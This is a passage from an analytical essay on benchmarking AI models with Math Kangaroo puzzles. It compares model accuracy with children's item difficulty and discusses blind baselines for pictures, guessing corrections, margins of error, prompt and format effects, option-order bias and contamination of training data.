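The true relation was probably stronger than this, because a single answer is a noisy measure of how hard an item is for a model. Suppose a model had a 70% chance of solving each item that children find easy and a 30% chance of solving each item they find hard, with equal numbers of each. Its difficulties would match the children's perfectly, but because of luck in any one run, the correlation between item type (easy or hard) and the model's result (right or wrong) would be only about 0.4. With chances of 60% and 40%, it would be 0.2. The children's difficulty indices are far less noisy, since each averages hundreds or thousands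 of answers. Researchers could reduce the noise in the model's results by asking each question twenty times and using the share of correct answers.

The study also correlated the models' answers with entropy, a measure of how widely the children's answers were spread over the five options. Entropy is high when children disagree, which usually means the item is hard. The correlations were mostly negative. If a right answer counts as 1, this means the models did worse on the items that divided the children. GPT-4o's entropy correlations support this reading, because they are nearly equal in size to its difficulty correlations but opposite in sign. Cherian and colleagues instead took the negative correlations as a sign that the items that divided children did not confuse the models much.

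The correlations with the discrimination index were also mostly negative, and the researchers suggested that models do better on items that need little reasoning. A simpler explanation is possible, because very easy items can't discriminate much. If 95 of 100 children solve an item, the index can't exceed 0.25, even when all five who fail are in the bottom fifth. A model that solves more of the easy items will therefore tend to solve more of the items with a low index.

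Torres-Camps and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Catalan pupils and got erratic results. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the correlation with the difficulty index was 0.92 at level 1 and −0.44 at level 3. They could not find a clear explanation, but the small number of items probably explains most of it. With about 14 items, chance alone will often produce correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. Of the 56 correlations they report between difficulty and the models' accuracy, only four lie outside about ±0.53, and roughly three would be expected to if there were no relation.

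Three of those four are negative values at level 3, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Kimi-Thinking-2506. The models may have failed on some of the same items at that level. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) offers some support for this. Across more than 20 models and subjects from medicine to mathematics, it found that models' estimates of difficulty were closer to each other than to how hard students found the items, and that larger models were not reliably better. So noise can't fully explain the weak correlations, though neither Kangaroo study had enough data to show how much of the difference is real.

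### What the averages leave out

The children in these records chose to take part, or a parent or teacher chose for them. Of the 60,504 US entrants listed in Math Kangaroo USA's *Math Kangaroo 2026 Statistics* (2026), 24,366 came from California and one from Wyoming. There were 11,033 third-graders and 146 twelfth-graders, so an average for American twelfth-graders describes only the few who still enter maths contests at 17 or 18. Grades are also hard to compare with each other, because the children's steady accuracy of 60% to 70% reflects both papers adjusted to their age and a group that becomes more selective with age.

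The Finnish contest is free and attracts a broader group, but *On the Math Kangaroo Finland* notes that many entrants probably have teachers keen on mathematics. The entrants solved, on average, at most 12 of the 21 problems, or 57%.

Children also have to decide which problems to skip. In Serbia, they lose points for wrong answers but not for blanks, so Stevanić, Milenković and Lužanin, in *Gender, Difficulty, and Domain*, treat the contest as a test of risk-taking as well as mathematics. The Finnish researchers suggest that older pupils skip more because they are better at judging which problems they can solve. A model that must always choose an option never has to make this judgement, so its score doesn't reflect that skill as a child's does.

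Children also work under a time limit, and no comparable limit applied to the models. American entrants have about three minutes per item in the lower grades and two and a half in the higher ones. A child may miss the last items only because time ran out, and the records don't always show whether this happened.

Each child also sits the paper once, while Torres-Camps and colleagues averaged three runs of each model. With thousands of children, good and bad days largely cancel out in the average, but they still affect the ranking, where the very top places go partly to strong pupils who were also lucky that day. A model whose scores vary little would therefore be slightly less likely to come first than its ability suggests.

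*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. It also recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For a grade 2 paper, a representative sample of second-graders would be more suitable. If the children worked under the same conditions as the models, researchers could compare the models with typical second-graders, which the contest records don't allow.

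### Comparing patterns instead of averages

Some of these problems matter much less when researchers compare the pattern of right and wrong answers. Selection, the clearest example, probably raises the children's average on every kind of item but has less effect on the differences between kinds.

In grades 1–2, the children in the SMART-840 breakdown scored slightly higher on image-text items (68.0%) than on text-only ones (64.5%), while GPT-4o scored 56 points lower on image-text items than on text-only ones. A more typical class would no doubt have scored lower on both kinds, but to resemble GPT-4o it would have to solve nearly all the text-only items and only about a third of those with pictures. That is very hard to imagine in seven-year-olds, who often find reading harder. The Catalan pupils also found image-text items easier than text-only ones, while all the capable models in that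 study did better on text-only items. The same difference between children and models therefore appears in two studies with different children and different models, even though the studies had different results for which group scored higher overall.

Which puzzles children do well or badly on depends partly on who enters. Entrants who have practised on old papers will know some types of puzzle particularly well, and time pressure makes the last items look harder than they are. Some habits also come from the test format. A survey by Lukas Donner and colleagues, listed by Math Kangaroo USA, asked Austrian prizewinners about their test-taking strategies and identified several common ones.

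Wrong answers may be even more informative. If a model misses the glass problem, an answer of 200 grams would suggest that it took the same shortcut that misled the Austrian children, while 300 grams would suggest a different mistake. A researcher could count how often a model's wrong answer matches the children's most common wrong answer. With four wrong options, a model choosing among them at random would match about a quarter of the time.

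Much of the data for comparing models with children already exists. The Finnish organisers have published every contestant's choice on every problem from 2011 to 2021, so a researcher could give those papers to current models. For other contests, *MathArena*, a page from the Stanford lab AIMS, has AI models' responses to 1,734 individual problems.

The best models now make too few mistakes to show a pattern. GPT-5.5 made only about nine on MathArena's Kangaroo set. Weaker models may be more useful here. In a related experiment, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (*Take Out Your Calculators*, 2026) had open models play pupils of varying ability in grades 4, 8 and 12, then compared the results with the real difficulty of questions from the US national school assessment. Gemma predicted which questions pupils would find hard better than Llama and Qwen did, although it was weaker at mathematics.

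## Does the model use the picture?

The capable models scored much lower on image-text items than on text-only ones, which suggests that they have trouble with pictures. But a model can get some image-text items right without using the picture. To find out whether a picture matters, researchers have to remove or change it and ask the same question again.

### Pictures that a solver can do without

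Igualde-Sáez and colleagues give five examples of image questions from their four-language Kangaroo set, and a solver can answer at least two of them from the words alone. In one, Carmen writes the numbers 1 to 5 on the corners of a square-based pyramid, then adds the numbers around each face. Four of the sums are 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the solver must find the fifth.

The number at the top, a, belongs to four faces and each of the other numbers to three, so the five sums add up to 4a + 3(15 − a) = 45 + a. The known sums add up to 34, which leaves 11 + a for the fifth. That is too much for a triangular face, so the fifth sum must come from the square base, whose corners add up to 15 − a. Setting 11 + a equal to 15 − a gives a = 2, and the answer is 13. The solution doesn't depend on a picture, though one may help a child who has never seen such a pyramid.

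The other example is a geometry problem that begins "In the figure" and then states every fact in words. PQ, QS, SP and ST are equal, angle STP is 42°, QR is perpendicular to RS, and RST is a straight line. The solver must find angle PQR. Triangle PQS is equilateral, so its angles are 60°. Triangle PST has two angles of 42° and one of 96° at S. Because RST is straight, angle PSR is 180° − 96° = 84°, so angle QSR is 84° − 60° = 24°. Triangle QRS has a right angle at R, so angle SQR is 66°, and angle PQR is 60° + 66° = 126°.

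One item asks how many routes an ant can take from A to B without using any segment twice. This item does need its picture, because only the picture shows where the segments are.

The answer options can also make a picture unnecessary. Suppose an item asks how many spots a butterfly has on its two matching wings, and the options are 9, 11, 12, 13 and 15. The total must be even, so the answer is 12.

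Unnecessary pictures are common in ordinary schoolwork too. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan sorted 541 problems from a US curriculum for grades 6 to 8, each with one picture. They judged that only 376 (70%) could not be solved without the picture. One person labelled the problems and a second checked a sample of 153, because whether a picture is necessary or just useful is partly a matter of opinion.

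### The blind baseline

A blind baseline is a model's accuracy on image-text items when the researcher withholds the pictures. Suppose a model gets 70% of the items right with their pictures and 45% without. Researchers can attribute only the 25-point gap to the pictures. The other 45 points are not evidence that the model used them.

The gap between the scores with and without the picture is a net figure. On 100 items, the model might get 41 right both ways, 29 only with the picture and 4 only without it. It would then score 70 with the picture and 45 without, a gap of 25, but the picture helped on 29 items and may have misled the model on 4. Some of these changes will be luck, so a researcher should ask each question several times with the picture and several times without it.

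Even the 25 points do not all reflect reasoning. If a picture shows a price tag and the rest of the item is simple addition, a model gains a point for reading the tag. The ant puzzle is also worth one point, although the model has to see the segments and then count routes systematically.

A high blind score doesn't prove that a model ignores the picture, because a model that can answer an item without the picture may still use it to check the answer. The blind score also depends on how refusals are marked. If a model refuses to answer without the picture and the researcher counts that as wrong, the blind score on a five-option paper can fall to 0%, when guessing would have given 20%. This can exaggerate the picture's value by up to 20 points. For a fair comparison, the researcher should either make the model choose an option both with and without the picture or count each refusal as one-fifth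 of a correct answer.

### Comparing different items

Researchers testing models on Kangaroo puzzles have mostly compared puzzles that have pictures with different puzzles that don't. The table gives the overall results from Igualde-Sáez and colleagues, who tested models available in early 2025.

| Model | Image-text items | Text-only items | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.4% | 75.9% | 30.5 |
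| Qwen-VL 2.5 72B | 43.5% | 70.6% | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 65.3% | 25.1 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 7B | 32.5% | 47.3% | 14.8 |
| Pixtral-Large | 29.2% | 39.3% | 10.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 24.5% | 27.8% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 15.0% | 16.5% | 1.5 |

The text-only items that Igualde-Sáez and colleagues used were different questions from the ones with pictures. The paper's abstract describes the performance of some models as "nearly unchanged without visual input", which sounds like the result of a blind test, but no pictures were withheld.

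The table doesn't support the paper's claim that small gaps between scores on items with and without pictures are a sign that models underuse diagrams. The smallest gaps belong to models that scored near or below chance on both kinds of item. Llama couldn't do either kind, so its gap of 1.5 points doesn't show how it uses diagrams. A model that read every diagram perfectly could also have a gap near zero, since it might do equally well on both kinds.

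The large gaps are more informative, but they could have other causes. In M3Kang, the figure items and the text-only items cover very different mathematics. Torres-Camps and colleagues classify 513 of the 932 figure items (55%) as geometry, but only 90 of the 815 text-only items (11%). Algebra and arithmetic, the two subjects in which models generally do best, make up 6% of the figure items and 43% of the text-only items.

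The mix of subjects alone could produce a sizeable gap. If a model solved 80% of algebra and arithmetic items and 50% of all others, with or without a picture, it would score 63% on M3Kang's text-only items and 52% on its figure items, an 11-point gap unrelated to vision.

Subject alone can't explain the gap, because the models also did much better on text-only items within geometry and within logic. But a geometry problem stated entirely in words may be easier than one that needs a drawing. The comparison between item types on SMART-840 has the same weakness.

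Isolating the effect of a picture requires testing the same item with its picture changed or removed. M3Kang would be convenient for this because every item already exists as both text and an image. A blind run, using the text without the picture, would also test the team's suggestion that models solve many of the figure items for older pupils from the wording alone. If that is right, blind accuracy on figure items should rise with the level of the competition paper.

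### Changing the same item

MathVerse, the 2024 benchmark of geometry and function problems, did this by moving information between the text and the diagram. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues produced six versions of each problem. The problem about angle PQR shows how this works. The fullest version has all the text and the diagram. Another leaves out facts that are obvious from the drawing, such as that RST is a straight line. Others leave out properties that take a closer look, such as the right angle at R, or move measurements such as the 42° from the text into the drawing. One version presents the whole question as an image, and another has no diagram.

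The mathematics stays the same, so a model that reads diagrams well should score about the same on every version that contains all the facts, but models in early 2024 did not. Torres-Camps and colleagues cite the study as evidence that even leading models struggled with simple diagrams and sometimes did better without them. Those models are several generations old, but the design would work equally well on current ones.

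*MathSight*, the university-level benchmark from 2025, includes a blind test of its 661 picture problems. The problems came from a company's private documents, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The table compares vision-language models with text-only models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Input | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
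| Vision-language model, no picture | 50.53% | 61.72% |
| Vision-language model, with picture | 40.85% | 33.74% |
| Language model, with a caption of the picture | 28.74% | 25.42% |
| Language model, no caption | 24.05% | 24.66% |

Taken at face value, the results show that the pictures lowered both vision-language models' scores, by about 10 and 28 points. *MathSight* suggests that the pictures acted as noise that interfered with reasoning from the text. That could happen, but the smaller model's results are very hard to believe. With no picture, this model, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 did with the pictures (45.39%). It also scored 37 points higher than the language model from its own family on the same text. Training a model on images may improve its handling of text a little, but hardly by that much. A fault in the prompt or the marking seems more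 likely, especially as an AI model did the marking. Until someone repeats the test with other models, these results are weak evidence that pictures lower scores.

*MathSight* also concludes that pictures contribute less as problems get harder. Its blind results can't show such a trend because they are overall scores for each model, and 603 of the 661 problems are at graduate level, which leaves few easier ones for comparison. The conclusion may still be true, because most of the set is calculus. A calculus problem usually gives its function as a formula and includes the graph only as an illustration, so a model can ignore the graph without losing information.

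*MathSight* also compares results on hand-drawn and photographed versions of the figures. GPT-5 was right on all three versions of 34% of the problems and wrong on all three of 48%, so its result was the same across versions for 82% of the problems. *MathSight* takes this as a sign that the model reads the words and doesn't see the figure, but a person who looked carefully at every figure would also give the same answer to a neat drawing and a sketch of the same triangle. To find out whether a model uses a figure, a researcher has to change something that affects the answer, such as the size of an angle, and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

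In a cleaner blind test, Croteau and Heffernan gave six models the 376 problems they had judged to need their figures, three times with the figure and three times without. Three of the models (o3, o4-mini and Grok 4) reason at length before answering, and the other three (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Grok 2 Vision) don't. With the figures, the best of the reasoning models scored in the mid-50s, and the others between the mid-30s and the low 40s. Without the figures, the models mostly declined to answer and were rarely right when they guessed.

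Almost all of the models' success on these problems therefore depended on the figures. This doesn't contradict the results from MathVerse and *MathSight*, because Croteau and Heffernan had removed the problems that could be solved from the text alone, and scores on a blind test depend on the problems as much as on the model. The refusals are also a good sign for tutoring, since a tutor should notice when a figure is missing. A contest benchmark that always requires an answer letter would not detect this ability.

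Even without a blind test, a very high score on a contest paper is evidence that the model used the pictures. A model that did not use the pictures, but solved every item that can be solved from the words and guessed on the rest, would have an expected score of 1 − 0.8q, where q is the share of items that need their pictures. About 69% of the items in the US papers have pictures. If 70% of those pictures are necessary, as in Croteau and Heffernan's problems, q is about 0.48 and the model would score about 62%.

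Both percentages come from other sets of problems, so they are only a rough guide to MathArena's Albanian paper. But a model could reach GPT-5.5's 94.9% without using the pictures only if no more than about 6% of the items needed them. Unless GPT-5.5 had memorised answers or the options gave a great deal away, it must have used most of the pictures that were needed. GPT-4o's scores of 40% to 50% could have come largely from the text, so the same argument doesn't show whether it used the pictures.

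### A benchmark chosen to need pictures

Another approach is to collect only questions that seem impossible to answer without the picture. *Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Explicit Visual Dependency* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, April 2025) does this with VCBench, a set of 1,720 questions from Chinese textbooks for grades 1 to 6. Every question has at least two images, and the average is 3.9. Many have pictures as answer options. For example, one asks which clock face shows a time a little past 11, and another asks which of four flat shapes won't fold into a cube.

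A question with several images may not need them, so it would have been useful to test the models without the images too. But a model that can't see the clock faces has nothing to choose between. Random guessing would score 29.83%, since many questions have only three options. The best of the 26 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 49.77%, and people scored 93.30%.

Wang, Sun and colleagues also tested the models on the same questions with the text and all the images combined into one large image. Qwen-VL-Max's score rose from 47.03% to 57.03%, and GPT-4o's from 40.29% to 45.52%, but LLaVA-OneVision-72B's fell from 47.67% to 39.24%. Both formats contained the same information, so some of the errors must have come from how the images were presented. For Qwen-VL-Max, at least 10 points of the gap between the model and people were not due to difficulty with elementary mathematics.

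### Separating seeing from reasoning

When a model fails on an item that needs its picture, it may have misread the picture or reasoned badly from a correct reading. Giving the model an exact description in words can help show which happened. If it still fails with every relevant fact as text, it has a problem with reasoning.

Suppose the model that scored 45% without pictures and 70% with them scores 90% when exact descriptions replace the pictures. The 20-point gain over pictures is an estimate of what the model loses by misreading them. It probably loses most of the remaining 10 points through errors in reasoning.

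The description has to be complete without doing part of the solver's work. For the puzzle about a brochure with windows in its flaps, it should give the nine numbers and the position of each window on the open flap. It shouldn't say where the windows land when the paper is folded, because the solver has to work that out. Croteau and Heffernan point to the guidelines for describing diagrams to pupils who can't see them, and propose descriptions of this kind as a next experiment. The guidelines ask the writer to name the points and shapes, state relations such as parallel lines, and give scales and units.

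The captions in *MathSight* raised the larger language model's accuracy by less than 5 points and the smaller one's by less than 1. But a caption may call a picture "a graph of a function with two peaks" and leave out the coordinates that the solver needs. The comparison with the vision-language models also involves a change of model. The poor results with captions therefore don't show that the language models would have failed with all the facts.

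Two experiments on hidden-information puzzles test this more directly, and their results differ. In Pothiraj and colleagues' counting task, giving GPT-4o the positions of the visible objects as text removed more than a third of its error, so misreading the image caused a good part of it. But when Yilmaz and colleagues described paper-folding problems in text, o3 still failed three-quarters of them, so reading the pictures better would not alone have prevented most of its failures.

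Researchers can also sort errors by reading the models' replies, without making new versions of the items. Wang, Sun and colleagues had people do this for four models on VCBench. Misreading the images was the most common error for all four, accounting for about 62% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors. Calculation errors made up only 4% to 7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for faulty logic, which made up about 33% of its errors, compared with about 15% of GPT-4o's.

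These shares need careful interpretation, because when a model misreads a picture, its reply doesn't show whether it could have reasoned correctly from an accurate reading. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had read every picture correctly and made no other mistakes on the questions where it had misread one, its score would have risen from 49.77% to about 81%. This upper limit is still 12 points below the human score.

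Seeing and reasoning may not be separate abilities. Croteau and Heffernan examined 83 problems on which models that reason at length got different results from other models. The other models failed mainly by misreading the figure, while the reasoning models more often gave a right answer with an adequate explanation. The 83 problems are not a typical sample, since the researchers picked them for the disagreement. But the results suggest that more reasoning can reduce errors that look like failures of sight, perhaps because checking the work exposes readings that make no sense, such as a 190° angle in a triangle.

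Tests that require almost no mathematics avoid some of this difficulty. In their survey of related work, Croteau and Heffernan describe a 2026 test by Sun and colleagues called MATHEMETRIC, with 1,609 questions about 1,198 images. Models have to classify shapes, count objects, identify relations and locate things in a diagram. General-purpose models scored close to zero on the most fine-grained questions about location. Sun and colleagues also found that models that read a diagram poorly tend to rely on the text instead.

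### Reasoning in words and in images

Some results from older models fit the conjecture by Dekoninck and colleagues that models turn a picture into words and reason from those. Igualde-Sáez and colleagues found that models did well when the text was complete without the figure, and badly when the solver had to measure something against a scale or grid. The models also misjudged the areas of overlapping shapes, had trouble with curves, and treated stacked objects as if they all lay in one plane. Describing exactly how one curved shape overlaps another takes many more sentences than stating that an angle is 42°.

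If models do reason in words, writing out more steps should help most on puzzles that are easy to put into words. VCBench partly tests this, because Wang, Sun and colleagues ran three models on it with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table's cube questions include the one about flat shapes that fold into a cube, and its pattern questions include one about finding the beads missing from a string.

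| Questions | GPT-4o | Qwen-VL-Max | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, without written steps | 37.67% | 56.16% | 44.52% |
| Cubes, with written steps | 33.56% | 52.74% | 41.10% |
| Patterns, without written steps | 37.93% | 39.66% | 46.55% |
| Patterns, with written steps | 58.62% | 44.83% | 56.90% |

All three models improved on patterns and got slightly worse on cubes, as the conjecture predicts. But judging by the percentages, there were only 146 cube questions and 58 pattern questions. Each model's score on cubes fell by five or six questions, which could be chance. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that if a model misreads the shape at the start, extra steps can't correct the error, whether it reasons in words or in some other way.

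A stronger objection to the idea that words are the obstacle is that folding puzzles can be solved without picturing the fold, though people may picture it. In the picture-book puzzle, a model can work out where each hole lands from its column number. For a shape made of six squares, it can call one square the bottom and work out in words which side of the cube each other square becomes. This is slow and easy to get wrong, but it is ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which models have become very good at.

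In the experiment with coloured blocks, a little training of Qwen3.5-27B's language part removed much of the model's difficulty, which is also evidence against a fixed limit. Lack of practice with such puzzles would explain the earlier failures at least as well as an inability to think in images would.

A direct test would give a model the same folding puzzles as a picture alone, as an exact description, and as a picture with a drawing program for sketching the paper after each fold. In a fourth version, the model would write down the position of every edge and hole after each fold instead of sketching. If sketching helped much more than writing down positions, that would be good evidence that the model needed to reason with images. If both helped equally, its trouble would more likely be keeping track of the steps.

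## How much of a score is guessing, noise, test set-up or prior exposure?

A model's score can change without any change in its ability. The model may guess correctly by luck, give an answer in the wrong format or have seen a puzzle in training. The effects of guessing and of using few puzzles are fairly easy to calculate. Prior exposure is much harder to estimate, and we know of no published test that measures it for Kangaroo puzzles.

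### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and picks one of the five options at random on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and a fifth of the others, so its expected accuracy is p = k + 0.2(1 − k). Solving for k gives:

k = (p − 0.2)/0.8

Correcting for random guessing among five options lowers GPT-4o's score on SMART-840 from 42.5% to about 28% ((0.425 − 0.2)/0.8), and GPT-5.5's score on MathArena's Kangaroo set from 94.9% to about 94% ((0.949 − 0.2)/0.8). By this estimate, lucky guesses made up a third of GPT-4o's right answers but only about 1% of GPT-5.5's. The correction can't change the order of two models, but it widens every gap between them by a quarter.

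The formula assumes that a model either solves an item or guesses at random among the five options. A model that can rule out two of the options has a one in three chance of guessing right. If GPT-4o could do this on every item it didn't solve, the 0.2 in the formula would become 1/3, and the estimated share it solved would fall to about 14%. GPT-5.5's figure would still be 92%.

The correction can also take away too much. Only 13.1% of the Austrian pupils' answers to the question about sunny days at a hotel were right, which the formula turns into −9%. Most of those pupils weren't guessing, since almost half of the answers were the same tempting wrong number. A model that misreads a diagram and then calculates carefully isn't guessing either. If GPT-4o never guessed, its 42.5% needs no correction, so 28% is best treated as a rough middle value.

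### How precise is a score?

A benchmark contains only some of the puzzles a contest might have set, and another selection would have given a somewhat different score. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of items. GPT-5.5's score of 94.9% on 168 items has a margin of 3.3 percentage points either way.

| Number of items | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 95% accuracy |
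|---|---|---|
| 24 (one paper for younger children) | 20.0 points | 8.7 points |
| 168 (MathArena Kangaroo 2025) | 7.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 840 (SMART-840) | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,747 (M3Kang in English) | 2.3 points | 1.0 point |

On a 24-item paper, each item is worth 4.2 percentage points. The formula can also give intervals that go above 100% when a model scores high on a short test. For one set of research questions, Dekoninck and colleagues report an interval of 91.7% to 101.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

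Two models that answer the same items can be compared more precisely than these margins suggest, because only the items that exactly one of them solves affect the comparison. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues used a paired test of this kind to rank models in *MathArena*, the 2025 paper that introduced the platform. If GPT-5.5 solved every Kangaroo item that GPT-5.4 did and four more, that would still be weak evidence that it is the better model, because if two equally good models differed on four items, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

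The margin of error also doesn't account for faulty items, which can be common among the problems that strong models miss. Dekoninck and colleagues had 24 problems at a late stage of building Apex, their set of especially hard competition problems. After closer checking, they removed 12 because flaws made them unsolvable for the models.

### Why repeated runs don't remove the error

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers often run a benchmark several times and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the model's answers, but not on which puzzles the benchmark contains.

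Let q be the model's chance of solving a given item. With n items and r runs, the variance of the average score is:

(variance of q across items + average of q(1 − q)/r)/n

Only the second term shrinks as the number of runs grows. If a model always solves half of the items and always fails the other half, the second term is zero, and a hundred runs give the same margin of error as one.

Cherian and colleagues ran each model at least twice on SMART-840. Claude-3 Sonnet scored 51.6% on the grade 1–2 items with no spread between runs, but with only 120 items the margin of error is still about 9 points.

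Other models' scores varied much more between runs. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for GPT-4o in grades 1–2, 10.4 for Claude-3 Opus in grades 7–8 and 13.7 for Gemini-Flash in grades 9–10. The Gemini models had only two runs, so Gemini-Flash's two scores must have differed by at least 19 points, or 29 of the 150 items. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 points. A batch of failed requests or unreadable replies in one run seems a more likely cause.

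MathArena has changed how it calculates the margin of error when a model attempts each question more than once. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues collected four replies to each question but based the margin on the number of questions. The 2026 formula uses the total number of attempts and treats them all as independent. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 scored 43.9% on 57 research questions, with a reported margin of about 9 points, which fits two attempts at each question. Counting only the questions would give 13 points. The right figure lies between the two, and it is closer to 13 if the model tends to get the same questions right or wrong each time.

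### Prompts, formats and limits

Torres-Camps and colleagues asked models to put their reasoning under one heading and an answer letter, followed by a bracket, under another. MoonDream, a small open model, scored only 8.9% on the English items, below even the Gemma models and the 20% expected from guessing. If MoonDream guessed on every item, that score would mean the scoring program could read its answer about 45% of the time. The researchers blame the answer format in one part of their paper and limited training in reasoning in another. They could separate the two by reporting how many replies had no readable answer.

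A score can change considerably depending on how the test counts replies that the marking program can't read. If a model gives 40 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 20 unreadable ones, it scores 40% when the unreadable replies count as wrong and 50% when they are left out.

| Treatment of the 20 unreadable replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 40% |
| Give each a fifth of a mark, as for a random guess | 44% |
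| Leave them out of the total | 50% |
| Ask the model to restate its answers | 40% to 60% |

Dekoninck and colleagues began asking models to restate unreadable answers because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never marked its final answer as instructed, however detailed the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best model on M3Kang, so strong models can have trouble with formatting too.

A prompt can also stop a model from working through the problem. In 2024, Cherian and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer without any explanation. Its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 31.5% on algebra and from 49.5% to 17.6% on items about numbers, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o did much of its calculation by writing out the steps, so this prompt tested something closer to instant recall. Newer models that reason at length before they reply would probably lose much less.

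Prompts that encourage reasoning can also lower scores. When Dekoninck and colleagues first tested Gemini 3 Flash, it scored well below Google's own figures and sometimes failed easy problems while solving harder ones. The cause was the stock phrase "think step by step", which made the model stop reasoning too early. The model performed significantly better without the phrase, and the team removed it from all their prompts.

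Limits on computing can have effects of a similar size. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50% when Dekoninck and colleagues let it run code 200 times per problem instead of 20. The original limit was the same for every model, but the lower score understated what DeepSeek-v3.2 could do in ordinary use. The team now tries to reproduce a developer's published results before releasing its own. This catches many such faults, but only on benchmarks for which the developer has published results.

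### The order of the options

Some models favour certain answer positions. Testers can check for this by rotating the options and giving credit only if the model is right every time. With five options, a model that always chooses C scores 20% on the ordinary test and zero on the rotated test. A model that guesses afresh each time has one chance in 3,125 of getting all five rotations right.

*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for this method on MMStar, a general test of questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score fell from 37.8% to 26.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's fell from 62.0% to 56.0%. So 6 to 12 points of these models' ordinary scores came from questions they got right in some orders of the answer options but not in others.

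None of the Kangaroo studies reports a test that rotates the order of the answer options. Option order can't have a large effect on a model that scores near 95%, but it could on small models that score between 20% and 40%. On MathArena, the options are part of the screenshot, so this test would require five images of each item.

### What a model may have seen

Kangaroo papers are easy to obtain. Cherian and colleagues downloaded the US papers for a small fee, and organisers elsewhere publish theirs for free. Some benchmarks then republish the puzzles in a form convenient for training. Countries also share puzzles, so one that is new in one language may already be online in another. Translating an Albanian paper into English therefore gives only partial protection against prior exposure.

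The 2025 papers were public well before the four models in MathArena's Kangaroo comparison came out, but the models didn't necessarily memorise them. A model may be trained on a question once among billions of documents and retain nothing useful from it.

If a model can solve a share s of the items unaided and has memorised the answers to a share m, regardless of difficulty, its score is s + m(1 − s). A model that could solve 76% unaided would therefore need to have memorised about 79% of the answers to reach 94.9%. Training on the full paper with its answer key could lead to that much memorisation, because all the answers are in one document, but occasional exposure to a few puzzles could not.

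Exposure can also be indirect. Balunovic and colleagues count it as contamination when developers use a benchmark to choose settings or to decide between versions of a model. The chosen version may suit that benchmark unusually well even if the training data contained none of the benchmark's questions.

### Looking for direct evidence

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that its team checked one training collection for overlap with 62 tests. They flagged 0.19% of the documents as overlapping with at least one test, and 0.064% as overlapping with MathVista, a visual maths test. The team removed the flagged documents before training, but the overlap is direct evidence that items from a visual maths test, or close relatives of them, can end up in training data.

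The percentages are shares of the training collection, so they don't measure how much of MathVista it contained. In a collection of ten million documents, 0.064% would be 6,400 documents, which could cover a large part of a test or contain many copies of a few items.

In another check, *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found no matches between the images in ViRL39K, a training set for visual reasoning, and those in six maths benchmarks and four general ones. It compared image hashes, short codes calculated from each picture, which can miss a redrawn or cropped copy. The check also covered only one training set, and the models had already learned from much larger collections.

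Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to look for signs of prior exposure in the models' behaviour. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, which is text-only. For Kangaroo, contamination is only speculative. Cherian and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that models did better on papers for older children because the web contains more olympiad problems than puzzles for grades 1 and 2. The older children's papers also have a larger share of text-only items, which explains much of the pattern.

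A Danish dataset offers a weak, indirect check. Enevoldsen, Mosegaard and colleagues, in *Kænguruen Danish Math Competition*, put 106 items from the 2020 to 2024 papers into text form and tested four OpenAI models. They report no consistent trend by year, but all four models did best on the 2020 items and three did worst on those from 2024. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 91.3% on the 2020 items and 70.4% on the 2024 items.

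Contamination could produce this pattern, since older papers have had longer to spread online. But each year has only 17 to 27 items, and the 2020 items may have been easier. The agreement between the models adds little evidence, because they all answered the same questions. All five papers also predate all four models, so equal scores across the years wouldn't have ruled out contamination either.

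Methods for detecting prior exposure that were designed for text-only models can mislead when questions include pictures. One method hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in, assuming that only a model that has seen the question will succeed. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) points out that the picture often contains the missing words. Another method measures how predictable the text is to the model. For LLaVA-1.5-13b, questions from the training part of one dataset and the validation part of another were almost equally predictable, so this measure couldn't separate them.

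Testing a model without the pictures doesn't reliably show whether it has already seen the questions. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the MMStar questions and then tested it without the images. Its score rose from 19.4% to 26.9% after two passes through the questions, which looks like memorisation, but fell to 8.7% after a third. Rotating the order of the answer options also failed to expose some models that had trained on the test. Rotation lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score by about 6 points before it had trained on the questions, and by about as much after three passes had raised its ordinary score to 99.0%.

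### Fresh papers, private sets and access terms

The simplest defence against prior exposure is to test models on a new contest paper as soon as it comes out. Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena to do this, and its leaderboard flags any model released after the contest it is tested on. Kangaroo suits this method because its puzzles stay secret until March. But the contest is held only once a year, so testers of a model released in October have to use a seven-month-old paper or wait for the next one. A new puzzle may also closely resemble an old one.

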